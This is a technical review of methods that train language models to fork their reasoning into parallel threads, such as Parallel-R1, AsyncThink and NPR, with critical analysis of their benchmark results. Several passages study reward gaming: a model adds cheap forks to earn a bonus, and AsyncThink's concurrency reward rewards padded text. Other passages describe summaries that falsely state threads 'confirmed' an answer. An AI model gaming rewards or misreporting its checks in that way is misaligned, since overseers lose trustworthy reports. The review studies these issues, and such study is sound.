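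However, Lian and colleagues point out that time per token differs from the time a user waits for an answer. The extra tokens in Multiverse's task lists and conclusions offset some of the gain. In their slides, the developers call Multiverse a proof of concept and advise, "do not expect too much speedup on the current model".

Many of Multiverse-32B's answers contain no fork. Wu and colleagues found that its trigger rate, the share of answers with at least one fork, ranged from 76% on MATH500 to 45.8% on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles.

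## Parallel-R1: rewarding parallel thinking in mathematics

In *Parallel-R1* (September 2025), Tong Zheng and colleagues at Tencent's AI lab in Seattle and several universities used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3-4B-Base to fork its reasoning in general mathematics. Qwen3-4B-Base is a 4-billion-parameter Alibaba model that was pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. Pan and colleagues had used reinforcement learning only on Countdown, and Multiverse-32B had learned to fork only by imitation. Zheng's team wanted to make answers more accurate rather than faster.

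The model forks by writing a tag that opens a parallel block. Inside the block, it writes each thread between path tags. After the last thread, it writes a short summary between summary tags and continues its main solution. It can do this any number of times. As in Multiverse, the whole block stays in the model's context, but here the model writes no task list for its threads. It is just prompted to write at least two "distinct and independent" paths wherever a step might benefit from several perspectives.

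### Learning the format on easy problems

As with APR, training had to start from demonstrations. To get them, the researchers prompted a stronger 8-billion-parameter model, a DeepSeek version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, to solve problems in the parallel format. The model used a valid format in 83.7% of its solutions to 7,472 GSM8K problems, but in 0.0% of its solutions to 17,916 harder problems from a collection called DAPO, with the same prompt and settings.

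These percentages measure only format. The team's program checks that each closing tag matches the most recent open one, but it doesn't check whether two threads differ or whether either is useful. The 0% result also comes from one small model and one prompt. Yang and colleagues did obtain parallel traces for hard problems, but they used a conversion process that Zheng's team considered too complex and costly to scale.

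The researchers therefore used easy problems to teach the format and left the hard ones to reinforcement learning. Training had three stages:

1. **Imitation.** The model copies the GSM8K solutions for 58 updates. After this, 95.6% of its answers to the test problems contain a fork.
2. **Reinforcement learning on GSM8K.** For 35 updates, an answer earns +1 if it is correct and contains at least one parallel block, and −1 otherwise. A correct answer without a fork therefore scores as badly as a wrong one.
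3. **Reinforcement learning on DAPO.** For 300 updates, the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct.

Parallel-R1 has two variants. One uses ordinary attention, so the model can use the text of earlier threads to choose a different approach for the next one. However, it then has to write the threads one after another, which saves no time. The other variant isolates the threads with a mask like Multiverse's.

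Including the second stage raised the ordinary-attention variant's average score over four benchmarks from 46.6% to 48.9%, but lowered the isolated variant's from 47.1% to 38.5%. The researchers suspect that attention patterns learned on easy problems transfer poorly to hard ones. They therefore trained the isolated variant on the DAPO problems directly after imitation, which they extended from 58 updates to 230.

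### A gain that shrank on repetition

The abstract of *Parallel-R1* reports an 8.4% accuracy improvement over a sequential model. This is a relative figure. The ordinary-attention variant averaged 48.9%, 3.8 percentage points above the 45.1% for the same base model after GRPO on DAPO alone.

*Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) repeats the training as a comparison for its own method, using the same base model and problem sets but half the batch size. The table shows the share of correct answers in both sets of experiments, with averages over the same four columns.

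| | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: sequential GRPO | 14.8% | 18.5% | 63.6% | 83.5% | 45.1% |
| Original: ordinary attention | 19.2% | 19.4% | 70.5% | 86.7% | 48.9% |
| Original: isolated threads | 19.0% | 16.3% | 67.5% | 84.5% | 46.8% |
| Repeat: sequential GRPO | 16.0% | 17.9% | 61.4% | 82.9% | 44.6% |
| Repeat: ordinary attention | 18.1% | 17.1% | 62.0% | 82.0% | 44.8% |
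| Repeat: isolated threads | 18.3% | 16.5% | 63.6% | 83.2% | 45.4% |

In the repeat, the average gain with ordinary attention is only about a quarter of a point. Both forking variants still score about two points higher than sequential GRPO on AIME 2025, but they score lower than it on AIME 2024.

Qian and colleagues also measured token use at step 175, partway through training. The forking model wrote 7% fewer tokens per problem than the sequential one but 13% more per solved problem, because it solved a smaller share of the problems.

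Some of the original gain may come from the imitation stage rather than from forking. The forking models imitated thousands of solutions by a stronger model, and for the ordinary-attention variant this step alone raised the average from 6.6% to 36.0%. Zheng's team gave one sequential baseline extra reinforcement learning on GSM8K, after which it averaged 45.3%. But neither baseline imitated the stronger model's solutions in sequential form, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of forking from the effect of imitating a stronger model.

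### Paying the model to fork

For the isolated variant, the researchers compared three rewards on the DAPO problems. The accuracy reward depends only on the final answer. The parallel reward adds a bonus for forking:

- +1.2 for a correct answer with at least one parallel block
- +1.0 for a correct answer without one
- −1.0 for a wrong answer, with or without a fork

The alternating reward uses the accuracy reward for eight of every ten training steps and the parallel reward for the other two.

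| Reward | Trigger rate | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 13.6% | 17.7% | 18.3% | 69.7% | 82.6% | 47.1% |
| Parallel | 80.3% | 17.7% | 15.2% | 59.4% | 81.7% | 43.5% |
| Alternating | 63.0% | 19.0% | 16.3% | 67.5% | 84.5% | 46.8% |

The bonus is small and, according to the *Parallel-R1* project page, only correct answers can receive it. It still raised the trigger rate from 13.6% to 80.3%, partly because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group. On a problem the model always solves, a reward difference of 0.2 can therefore produce a full-strength update.

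With the parallel reward at every step, accuracy on AMC 2023 dropped by 10.3 points, and average accuracy was below the sequential model's. Zheng's team concludes that the reward led the model to prioritize the parallel format over correctness. Any well-formed block could earn the bonus if the final answer was right, however little its threads contributed.

The researchers prefer the alternating reward because it keeps the trigger rate high without losing much accuracy. That is a good compromise if forks are valuable in themselves. It offers no clear advantage in accuracy, since the average score is 0.3 points lower than with the accuracy reward. Xie and Lian likewise conclude that the alternating schedule made the model fork more but had little effect on overall accuracy.

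The case for it is slightly better when the model gets many attempts. With 16 attempts per problem, the alternating model solved 42.2% of the AIME 2025 problems at least once, compared with 37.8% for the accuracy-reward model. It also led on AMC 2023, 91.5% to 88.9%, but trailed on AIME 2024, 31.8% to 33.2%.

Differences of this size could be due to chance. Qian and colleagues trained seven versions of their own model that differed only in how the opening words of two threads were compared when calculating a small bonus. Accuracy on AIME 2025 ranged from 17.1% to 20.8%, a wider range than the three rewards produced in the original experiment. The trigger rate on the same problems ranged from 38% to 75%, and the version that forked most often scored only 17.9%.

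In their repeat of Parallel-R1, the model forked on 94.6% of MATH problems and 77.8% of AMC problems, but on only 54.6% of AIME 2025 problems and 52.1% of AIME 2024 problems, the two hardest sets. This doesn't fit well with the original description of forking as a response to "critical steps" where the model is uncertain. One possible explanation is that the model learned to fork from grade-school problems and does so most readily on problems that resemble them.

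### From exploring to verifying

Zheng's team also tracked where in a solution the model forks. They divided the position of a block's first token by the solution's length, so 0 is the start and 1 is the end. The average rose steadily during reinforcement learning.

Parallel-R1 interprets this as a change in why the model forks. Early in training, the model can't yet solve many problems directly, so it forks to explore different approaches. Later, it finds an answer in a single line of reasoning and then forks to verify it. The paper argues that the reward encourages this change because forking early in a solution can introduce an error, while forking after reaching an answer carries little risk.

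The paper's evidence is the average position and two example solutions to the same problem. The task is to find the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which the number written as 17 divides the number written as 97. These numbers equal b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. That leaves b = 21 and b = 49, with a sum of 70.

In the early example, the model forks as soon as it writes the two expressions. One thread finds the bases 21 and 49 through muddled reasoning. The other makes an algebra mistake and finds no valid base, although the caption describes both as reaching the correct answer. After the join, the model solves the problem again by a cleaner method and checks both bases by division. The threads explore different methods, but the final solution hardly depends on them.

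In the late example, the model has already found 70 when it forks. In one thread, it writes that the base must be large enough for the digits, which the problem already guarantees. In the other, it mentions an equation that could be solved, then adds that computing the remainder "as above" is simpler. Neither thread checks the answer, yet the model writes in its summary that the block "ultimately confirmed" it. Substituting 21 and 49 into the original condition would have checked the answer, and the early model did this without forking.

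Qian and colleagues give an example from their replication in which the model answers incorrectly. The problem asks how many complex numbers satisfy z⁵ = z̄, the conjugate of z. Apart from z = 0, every solution lies on the unit circle at an angle θ for which 5θ and −θ differ by a whole number of turns. This gives 6θ = 2πk and six solutions, for a total of seven. The model mistakenly writes 7θ = 2πk and counts eight. It then forks into two threads that both reuse the wrong equation, and writes in its summary that all paths confirmed eight.

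These examples are too few to show how often late forks fail as checks, and Qian and colleagues chose theirs to illustrate a weakness that their method addresses. But the examples show that a fork's late position is poor evidence that it checks the answer. The average position could also rise because early forks disappear faster than late ones, even if the model uses the remaining forks as it did before. When the reward includes a bonus for forking, the model can earn it easily by adding a short block after the answer. A better test would count how often a late block corrects a wrong answer and how often it changes a right answer to a wrong one.

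### Threads that repeat each other

A second derivation is a useful check only if it can fail in a different way from the first. Qian and colleagues took 1,156 two-thread blocks from step 200 of their replication of Parallel-R1 and used another language model, GPT-5-mini, to score how similar the threads in each pair were in method and structure. The score was at least 0.9 for 61.8% of the pairs. The wording varied more than the methods, with more than half of the distinct tokens in an average pair appearing in only one thread.

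The design of the fork makes this likely because the parent gives its threads no separate tasks, so in the isolated variant they are little more than repeated samples. Qian and colleagues instead attribute this to the outcome reward, which they argue drives all threads towards the method that most reliably gives the right answer. However, an outcome reward would also favour varied threads if these led to more correct answers, and the researchers acknowledge that their argument doesn't prove threads must become identical.

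Their remedy is a bonus of up to 0.1 when two threads begin with different tokens. They apply it, together with a bonus for correct format, in two of every ten training steps. The threads then shared far less vocabulary, but accuracy on AIME 2025 rose only from 18.3% to 18.5%. It rose by 1.7 points on AIME 2024, 0.8 on AMC 2023 and 1.3 on MATH. Threads that begin with different tokens can still use the same method, so the experiment is a weak test of whether using different methods would help more.

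### Forking as a temporary training aid

Forking might still help during training even if the finished model rarely does it. To test this, Zheng's team trained the isolated variant with the alternating reward for 200 steps, then switched to the accuracy reward alone. After the switch, the model forked less and less, while its accuracy on AIME 2025 kept rising to a peak of 25.6%.

The researchers call this use of forking an "exploration scaffold". Reinforcement learning can settle too early on a mediocre strategy. They think making the model fork forces it to try more approaches and so find better strategies, which it keeps using after it stops forking.

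*Parallel-R1* reports its peak score of 25.6% as a 42.9% improvement. The conference abstract says this is relative to "the sequential RL baseline", meaning the model trained with GRPO without forks. That implies a baseline score of 25.6 / 1.429 ≈ 17.9%. But the sequential GRPO model scores 14.8% in the paper's main results, which would make the gain 73%. The 17.9% is probably the highest point on the sequential model's own training curve, in which case the paper is comparing two peaks. The difference between 25.6% and 17.9% is 7.7 points, or about 37 more correct answers out of 480 attempts (16 at each of 30 problems).

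A peak overstates a model's accuracy because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. Suppose a model's true accuracy stays the same over 20 measurements, each with a random error whose standard deviation is 1.5 points. The highest score will be about 2.8 points too high on average. Comparing two peaks removes most of this bias if both runs have a similar number of measurements and similar noise. A gap of 7.7 points is also larger than this kind of noise would usually produce.

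The result is therefore reasonable evidence that this run reached a higher accuracy on AIME 2025 at some point. It doesn't show how good the model was at the end of training, whether it improved on the other benchmarks, or whether a second run would do the same. Others can test repeatability by rerunning the second phase from the step-200 model, which TongZheng1999 released for that purpose as *Parallel-R1-Unseen_Step_200*.

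The gain is harder to attribute to forking. That would require a comparison with a model that had the same imitation stage and the same amount of reinforcement learning, but no reward for forks. The closest is the isolated variant with the accuracy reward throughout, which finished at 17.7%, but the researchers don't report its peak. Part of the improvement after step 200 may also come from removing the forking bonus, since a constant bonus lowered accuracy on three of the four benchmarks in the reward comparison.

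Qian and colleagues ran another indirect test, giving models up to 256 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem. If forking during training taught a wider range of strategies, the forking model should solve more of the problems at least once.

| Attempts per problem | Sequential GRPO | Repeat of Parallel-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 18.3% |
| 16 | 33.3% | 38.5% |
| 64 | 48.3% | 47.9% |
| 128 | 52.4% | 49.3% |
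| 256 | 56.0% | 50.9% |

The forking model did better with few attempts but worse with many, so it seems to have become more reliable on a narrower set of problems. This is only weak evidence against the scaffold explanation because the experiment didn't include the switch to an accuracy reward at step 200.

The decline in forking is better supported because it occurred in both variants. After imitation training, 95.6% of answers contained forks. By the end of training on DAPO with the accuracy reward, that share had fallen to 27.3% with ordinary attention and 13.6% with isolated threads. Xie and Lian ask whether the decline comes from unstable training, a badly designed reward or a real conflict between forking and the sequential text used in pretraining.

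An outcome reward doesn't always discourage forking. On Countdown, it led APR to start more child threads, each of which had its own context window and could search a different part of the puzzle. In Parallel-R1, all the threads take up space in one context and many repeat the same method, so another fork is less likely to correct a wrong answer.

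## AsyncThink: forking and joining at separate moments

In APR, Multiverse and Parallel-R1, the main line of reasoning stops at a fork and resumes only when every thread has ended. *The Era of Agentic Organization* (Chi, Dong and colleagues, October 2025) introduced AsyncThink, a Microsoft Research system in which the main line continues while its threads run and collects each result when it needs it.

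In AsyncThink, the parent thread is the organizer and its child threads are workers. Both roles use the same model with different prompts. The organizer starts a worker by writing a sub-query between numbered fork tags, and later collects the answer by writing a join tag with the same number. If the worker has finished, its answer goes straight into the organizer's text. Otherwise the organizer pauses until the answer arrives. A pool of capacity c allows one organizer and up to c − 1 workers at a time.

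The tags are ordinary text, so AsyncThink needs no change to the model's attention. An organizer that never forks is a sequential model, and sending the whole question to every worker is close to independent sampling.

### A run with two workers

One of AsyncThink's training tasks is a harder version of Countdown, in which the model must find four different ways to reach a target, each using three to six of the given numbers. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5, 8, 12, 20 and 40, the target is 60, and the capacity is three. The table shows an invented run, with time measured in tokens.

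| Time | Organizer | Worker 1 | Worker 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | Forks a search for products with 20 | | |
| 100–160 | Forks a search for products with 3 | Searches | |
| 160–300 | Tries sums | Returns (8 − 5) × 20 | Searches |
| 300–400 | Finds 40 + 12 + 8, then joins worker 1 | Finished | Searches |
| 400–500 | Checks worker 1's solution, then joins worker 2 | | Searches |
| 500–660 | Waits | | Returns 3 × (12 + 8) and 3 × (40 − 20) |
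| 660–750 | Writes the four solutions | | |

Each worker receives general instructions for the task and its own sub-query, but can't see the reasoning of the organizer or the other worker. The organizer receives only the short summary that a worker writes at the end, and only after the join. When the organizer reaches the join for worker 1 at time 400, the summary is ready, so it continues at once. It has to wait at the join for worker 2 at time 500 because that worker is still writing.

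To calculate the critical path, Chi and colleagues cut the organizer's text at each join. Let tᵢ be the time at which join i is complete, with t₀ = 0, and let fᵢ be the number of tokens the organizer writes between the previous join and this one. If it finished writing the matching fork at time s, and the worker wrote w tokens, then

tᵢ = max(tᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ, s + w).

The first term is the time at which the organizer asks for the answer, and the second is the time at which the worker finishes. In the example:

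- First join: max(0 + 400, 100 + 200) = 400
- Second join: max(400 + 100, 160 + 500) = 660
- Final answer: 660 + 90 = 750

The organizer writes 590 tokens and the workers 700, so the acceleration ratio is 1,290 / 750 = 1.72. The calculation leaves out the time the model needs to read prompts and summaries, and the researchers describe it as a lower bound.

A system that forks and then waits could run the search for sums in a third thread. But it couldn't check worker 1's solution until worker 2 had also finished, so its critical path would be 160 + 500 + 100 + 90 = 850 tokens. AsyncThink removes from that path the 100 tokens of work that depend on only one worker. If a problem has no such work, separating the join from the fork saves no more than an extra thread would.

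The organizer also has to name the worker whose answer it wants, without knowing which workers have finished. If it had asked for worker 2 first, at time 400, it would have waited until 660 while worker 1's answer was ready.

### Demonstrations with random structures

Training starts with imitation, as in APR and Parallel-R1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, looked for independent parts in each problem and wrote example texts for both roles, and a program removed those with format errors. Without instructions on when to fork and join, GPT-4o nearly always either forked and joined one worker at a time or started all the workers before joining any. The researchers wanted the model being trained to try other patterns later, so they drew random sequences of forks and joins and told GPT-4o to follow them.

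The team then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on about 25,500 examples for Countdown and, separately, 43,000 for mathematics. Afterward, the model could write valid tags but scored only 0.0% on Countdown and 3.6% on AMC 2023.

### Three rewards

Reinforcement learning uses GRPO. The organizer's text and all its workers' texts count as one rollout and share one advantage. The update skips the summaries inside the organizer's text, because the organizer didn't write them. The reward has three parts:

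- The accuracy reward, R_A, is normally an outcome reward of 1 or 0. If a problem asks for n_s solutions and the model finds n_c different correct ones, R_A = min(n_c, n_s) / n_s. Three out of four earn 0.75.
- The format reward, R_FE, is a fixed penalty. It applies if the organizer reuses the number of a running sub-query, starts more workers than the pool allows, joins a worker that doesn't exist, or stops without an answer.
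- The concurrency reward, R_η, depends on how many workers are busy. If aₜ workers are writing at step t and the critical path has T steps, the average is η = (a₁ + a₂ + ... + a_T) / T, and R_η = min(η/c, τ) / τ. The reward stops growing once η/c reaches the threshold τ.

A rollout with a format error receives R_FE and nothing else. Any other rollout receives

R = R_A + λR_η,

where λ sets the weight of concurrency. The threshold is there because keeping workers busy is usually easier than solving the problem, and a model could otherwise chase that part of the reward.

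Unlike Parallel-R1's bonus, the concurrency reward also goes to wrong answers. It does not measure time saved. If worker 1 in the example had padded its text from 200 tokens to 300, it would still have finished by time 400, and the critical path would have stayed at 750, but η would have risen from 0.93 to 1.07.

The length limits give the model another reason to fork. In mathematics, the organizer can write only 512 tokens before it has to join a worker, after which it gets another 512. A model that never forks has to solve the whole problem in 512 tokens, so even a purely outcome-based reward would favour forking.

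### Accuracy and waiting time

On 400 Countdown problems, with one worker available, AsyncThink found all four solutions 89.0% of the time. The baselines were a sequential model trained by reinforcement learning, which scored 68.6%, and a vote over two of that model's answers, which scored 70.5%. As with APR, checking the solutions would have been a stronger baseline than voting, because the vote picks the four most frequent solutions out of about eight, most of which may occur only once.

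For mathematics, Chi and colleagues used up to three workers and compared AsyncThink with sequential models and with votes over four independent answers. They limited the baselines to about 1,000 or 2,000 tokens per answer, measured critical paths in tokens, and averaged all results over five runs.

| | AIME 2024 | Critical path | AMC 2023 | Critical path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, 1K limit | 24.7% | 1,023 | 59.5% | 990 |
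| Sequential, 2K limit | 35.3% | 2,048 | 67.0% | 2,001 |
| Vote over four, 1K limit | 24.7% | 1,024 | 61.9% | 1,030 |
| Vote over four, 2K limit | 38.7% | 2,048 | 72.8% | 2,031 |
| AsyncThink | 38.7% | 1,468 | 73.3% | 1,460 |

The abstract's "28% lower inference latency" is the difference in critical path between the last two rows, so it is measured in tokens, not seconds. Accuracy is nearly the same in both rows. The baselines write almost exactly as much as their limits allow, so the 28% depends on the chosen limit. The researchers also compared the methods across a range of limits, which is a better test, and AsyncThink was more accurate than the baselines for a given critical path.

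These experiments all use very short length limits. DeepSeek's cap for R1 was at least 16 times the longer limit. The experiments don't show whether the advantage would remain if the sequential model had room to finish its reasoning.

### What each part of training adds

The researchers also removed one part of the training at a time. The concurrency column gives η/c as a percentage.

| | Countdown | Concurrency | Critical path | AMC 2023 | Concurrency | Critical path |
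|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 89.0% | 64.7% | 4,525 | 73.3% | 44.8% | 1,460 |
| No concurrency reward | 85.3% | 61.3% | 6,251 | 71.3% | 26.1% | 1,933 |
| No imitation | 64.8% | 50.0% | 3,434 | 54.9% | 25.0% | 1,008 |
| No reinforcement learning | 0.0% | 49.2% | 1,988 | 3.6% | 33.3% | 1,397 |

Concurrency on Countdown couldn't exceed 50% under the paper's definition, because only one of the two places in the pool belongs to a worker. The reported values make sense if the organizer also counts while it is writing. In that case, η is the acceleration ratio, about 1.3 on Countdown and 1.8 on AMC 2023, and a run with no overlap scores 50% on Countdown and 25% on AMC 2023.

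On this reading, AsyncThink wrote roughly 2,600 tokens in total per AMC problem. The vote over four answers could use up to 8,192 tokens for about the same accuracy, so AsyncThink's saving would be larger than the 28%.

Without the concurrency reward, the overlap on AMC almost disappeared, but AsyncThink's organizer kept forking. Its critical path averaged 1,933 tokens, which it couldn't have reached without joining workers to renew its 512-token allowance. It must have spent nearly all of the workers' running time waiting, so it worked sequentially despite the forks. Accuracy fell by only two points. Parallel-R1, by contrast, mostly stopped forking when forking wasn't rewarded. On Countdown, most of AsyncThink's overlap survived without the reward, so the loss of overlap depends on the task or the settings.

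The model trained without imitation also learned to fork, presumably because its prompt explains the tags, but its workers never ran at the same time as the organizer. The demonstrations apparently taught the organizer to continue after a fork, which instructions and reward alone did not.

### When the organizer forks and joins

On Countdown, the average number of forks rose during reinforcement learning. The critical path first climbed to its limit of about 8,000 tokens, then fell as more work overlapped. These averages show that the model forks more and waits less, but the paper gives only examples of how it chooses when to fork or join.

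In one example, the target is 888, and the organizer sends its worker to look for solutions based on multiplication while it tries other combinations itself. After the join, it counts what is still missing and forks again with a new sub-query. This divides the work sensibly, and the second fork depends on the result of the first. In a geometry problem, by contrast, three workers calculate the same angle with different set-ups and all get a cosine of 1/3, which checks the answer but doesn't divide the work.

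The team tried to encourage the first pattern by adding a reward for forking after a join, so that the organizer would build on earlier results. But training became unstable, and in some runs the organizer ended up forking and joining one worker at a time.

Chi and colleagues tested transfer by giving the Countdown models 400 Sudoku puzzles on a 4×4 grid. AsyncThink solved 89.4%, compared with 84.2% for the vote and 65.7% for the sequential model. Its critical path of 2,853 tokens was 23% shorter than the vote's but 39% longer than the sequential model's. The sequential model had also trained on Countdown, so AsyncThink's lead over it probably comes from forking, though the extra tokens may account for part of it.

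The same model also forked on a graph problem from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects. It had to find the smallest set of nodes that includes node 0 and touches every edge. While its worker examined sets containing node 4, the organizer wrongly settled on nodes 0, 1, 2 and 3. The worker returned nodes 0 and 4. The organizer checked each edge and adopted that answer.

### Later work on asynchronous forking

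The paper proposed letting workers fork workers of their own. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues trained models to do this with reinforcement learning in *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026). A parent calls subagents from a Python program, in sequence or in parallel. In a crafting game whose items have many separate components, 83.9% of these calls ran concurrently. On web research questions where each step depends on the last, only 1.6% did. Compared with a single agent on tasks that both solved, the recursive agent was 2.5 times faster in clock time on hard crafting tasks but 18 times slower on the research questions.

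The experiments are also relevant to AsyncThink's shared advantage. When each subagent earned a reward for its own subtask, the model solved 89% of medium-difficulty crafting tasks, compared with 79% when subagents inherited the main agent's reward. A bonus for the number of successful subagents led the model to launch many of them on easy, unnecessary subtasks. *Recursive Agent Optimization* avoids this by rewarding the proportion of subagents that succeed.

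Chi and colleagues also imagined organizations of thousands of agents. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) ran up to 1,024 coding agents at once in *Agensh*, a project that shares several authors with AsyncThink. These agents have no organizer or special training. They claim their own tasks and share their findings. Given six hours to rebuild the document converter pandoc, one agent passed 33.9% of the tests, and 1,024 agents working together passed 55.1%.

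*Message Passing Enables Efficient Reasoning* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) changes the join itself by letting a parent wait for whichever thread answers first and then stop the rest. The researchers used imitation to teach this to a 0.6-billion-parameter model on satisfiability problems, where one branch's solution makes the other branches unnecessary. The method was faster than ordinary fork and join at every problem size, especially when branch lengths were very uneven.

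An organizer that keeps working while its workers run can also make new mistakes. It can answer before joining all of them, for instance, which AsyncThink's format penalty doesn't cover. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, saw this kind of mistake in GPT-5.6 Sol, which they prompted to lead a team. With minimal instructions, a team whose lead waited took 3.5 times as long as a single agent, and one whose lead kept working took 1.4 times as long. But the second team scored about six points lower, and its lead often acted on partial results or finished before its workers did. Telling the lead to collect every report closed the gap in score but used up most of the time saved.

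In *Async-RBench*, Zeng, Ou and colleagues (2026) found a similar drawback in nine agents on 200 tasks. Average success was 26.0% when subagents' results arrived one by one during the main agent's work, and 29.7% when they arrived together at the end. Unlike AsyncThink's organizer, these agents didn't choose when to receive a result, and they weren't trained for this test. Some newer systems that do use reinforcement learning still avoid the problem. In *Mosaic* (2026), for example, the main agent waits for every subagent before it continues.

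## Native Parallel Reasoner: a model that forks on every problem

Parallel-R1 mostly stopped forking once its reward depended only on correct answers. Native Parallel Reasoner (NPR), which Wu and colleagues at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) released in December 2025, keeps forking because its training discards any answer that isn't written in parallel blocks. NPR also learns the format from its own attempts, whereas Multiverse, Parallel-R1 and AsyncThink used demonstrations from another language model.

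### Plans, steps and takeaways

NPR simplifies Multiverse's map, process and reduce stages. The model opens each block with a guideline containing one-sentence plans. The software starts a thread for each plan, where the model writes a step that carries out the plan without access to the other steps. After all the threads finish, the model writes a takeaway, in which it compares the results and decides whether to start another block or give the final answer. The model does no ordinary reasoning between blocks.

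One of the paper's examples is a problem about a triangle with angles of 54° at A and 52° at B. The altitudes from A and B meet at H, and the task is to find the angle AHB. The third angle is 180° − 54° − 52° = 74°, and AHB is always 180° minus the third angle, so it is 106°.

The model starts with three plans: a general property of altitudes, an argument from a four-sided figure whose corners lie on a circle, and the formula just given. All three threads end with the same subtraction, 180 − 74. The model then opens a second block with two plans for checking the result. In the first, it loses track of the angles but accepts 106° anyway, partly because the earlier approaches don't contradict it. In total, the model uses five threads on a problem that needs two lines of arithmetic, and at least one of the two checks fails to verify the answer.

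### Learning from its own answers

At first, Wu's team simply imposed the format on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and the model's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 47.5% to 17.5%. The team then trained the model in three stages, using the same 8,000 problems from a larger public set in each.

The first stage is reinforcement learning with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips any problem on which a group's attempts are all correct or all wrong. (Parallel-R1's harder problems came from the collection released with DAPO.) A well-formed answer earns +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. A malformed answer gets a penalty of up to 2, depending on how badly it breaks the format, so a slightly malformed answer can score better than a well-formed wrong one.

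Reinforcement learning can start without demonstrations because the model already follows instructions well enough to produce some valid blocks. Like one variant of Parallel-R1, the resulting model, NPR-Zero, still uses ordinary attention, so each step can draw on the earlier ones and the threads only look parallel.

In the second stage, NPR-Zero writes several solutions to each problem, and a program keeps those that are both correct and well formed. The researchers then fine-tune the original model, rather than NPR-Zero, on these solutions, this time with Multiverse's attention mask and position numbers. The filter doesn't check whether a step used something from an earlier one, so some examples may train the model to state results in a thread that the thread couldn't have reached by itself.

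This stage produces NPR-Beta, which writes threads that really are separate. The third stage trains the model further by reinforcement learning, running its threads in parallel during every attempt.

### Changes to the learning rule

For the third stage, Wu's team made four changes to DAPO and called the result Parallel-Aware Policy Optimization.

The researchers discard malformed rollouts before the update. NPR-Beta still makes occasional format errors, and a rollout with a missing tag can't be clearly divided into threads, so learning from it could damage the structure. The remaining rollouts are all well formed, so the reward depends only on the answer.

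The second change is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's, while still subtracting the group's mean reward. Wu and colleagues argue that once the malformed rollouts are gone, rewards within a group vary too little for the group's standard deviation to be a good divisor. Suppose seven of eight attempts at a problem are correct, so the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.66. The usual formula gives the wrong attempt an advantage of −1.75 / 0.66 = −2.65. If the standard deviation across the batch is 1, the new formula gives −1.75, so the lopsided group no longer gets an inflated update.

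The other two changes concern the tags. Training programs often make several updates from one batch of rollouts, so the model drifts away from the version that wrote them. To correct for this, the usual rule multiplies each token's advantage by an importance weight,

r = current probability of the token / its probability when the model wrote it.

It also clips the weight, so a token stops contributing to the update once r passes a limit. Suppose the upper limit is 1.2. A tag in a successful rollout whose probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.13 has r = 1.3 and no longer contributes, while a common word that has gone from 0.90 to 0.95 has r = 1.06 and still does. Clipping therefore tends to exclude rarer tokens from the update. Wu and colleagues say these often include the tags that start and end threads, which keeps the model from learning a strict structure.

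They therefore removed the clipping, so the tags always receive a gradient. But without a limit, r can become very large and make training unstable. So they also dropped the importance weights and updated the model only on rollouts from its current version, for which r would be 1 anyway. Each token then contributes its advantage times the gradient of its log probability.

These reasons are plausible, but the paper has no experiment that removes the four changes one at a time. Its results show that the changes work together, but not which of them matter.

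### Repairing the engine

Reinforcement learning needs a great many rollouts, and the Multiverse engine broke down under the load. Wu's team fixed four faults:

- **Memory.** When memory ran short, the engine could free the same piece of shared cache twice, which corrupted the context of threads still using it. The new engine keeps to a fixed memory budget, and clears and reassigns the cache before exceeding it.
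- **Length.** The engine counted only the longest thread towards the length limit. Five threads of 6,000 tokens counted as 6,000 rather than 30,000, which was the entire limit in training. The new engine counts every thread.
- **Invalid forks.** Some malformed blocks put the engine into a state its code didn't cover. A quick check now rejects them before any thread starts.
- **Repetition.** Threads tended to repeat themselves, so the engine applies a mild penalty of 1.02 to repeated tokens inside steps, but not in plans or takeaways.

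The penalty in the last repair makes the engine sample from slightly different probabilities than the model's own, and the new learning rule doesn't correct for the difference because it has no importance weights. With a penalty of 1.02, the effect is probably small.

### Accuracy

The table gives results for models that started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and its last column averages eight benchmarks. HMMT is a competition run by students at Harvard and MIT.

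| | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | HMMT 2025 | ZebraLogic | MATH500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 47.4% | 60.0% | 31.0% | 80.2% | 93.4% | 63.7% |
| Imitation, Multiverse's data | 42.9% | 46.7% | 20.8% | 60.2% | 81.6% | 50.1% |
| Imitation, own data, sequential | 37.1% | 52.1% | 22.5% | 72.8% | 92.0% | 58.2% |
| Imitation, own data, parallel | 42.9% | 50.8% | 23.3% | 76.1% | 91.6% | 59.0% |
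| Sequential reinforcement learning | 49.2% | 57.1% | 26.3% | 78.9% | 92.8% | 62.0% |
| NPR | 50.4% | 63.3% | 30.8% | 81.7% | 93.6% | 65.0% |

Wu and colleagues emphasise NPR's three-point lead over sequential reinforcement learning, but that baseline is weak because it scored below the original model, before any retraining. NPR leads the original model by only 1.3 points. It is ahead by about three points on each AIME, or some seven attempts out of 240, and slightly behind on HMMT. Three of the original model's scores, including those for AIME 2025 and HMMT, come from its developers' report rather than a fresh test under the same conditions. The safe reading is that NPR learned to answer everything in parallel blocks without losing accuracy. That is a real achievement, since the parallel format initially lowered its AIME 2025 score by 30 points, but it is not the same as making the model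 reason better.

Imitating the self-generated data gave an average score 8.9 points higher than imitating Multiverse's data. Wu and colleagues credit the "genuinely parallel" reasoning in the self-generated data, but the sequential version did almost as well, at 58.2%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from something else, perhaps that the model was imitating text close to what it would have written anyway.

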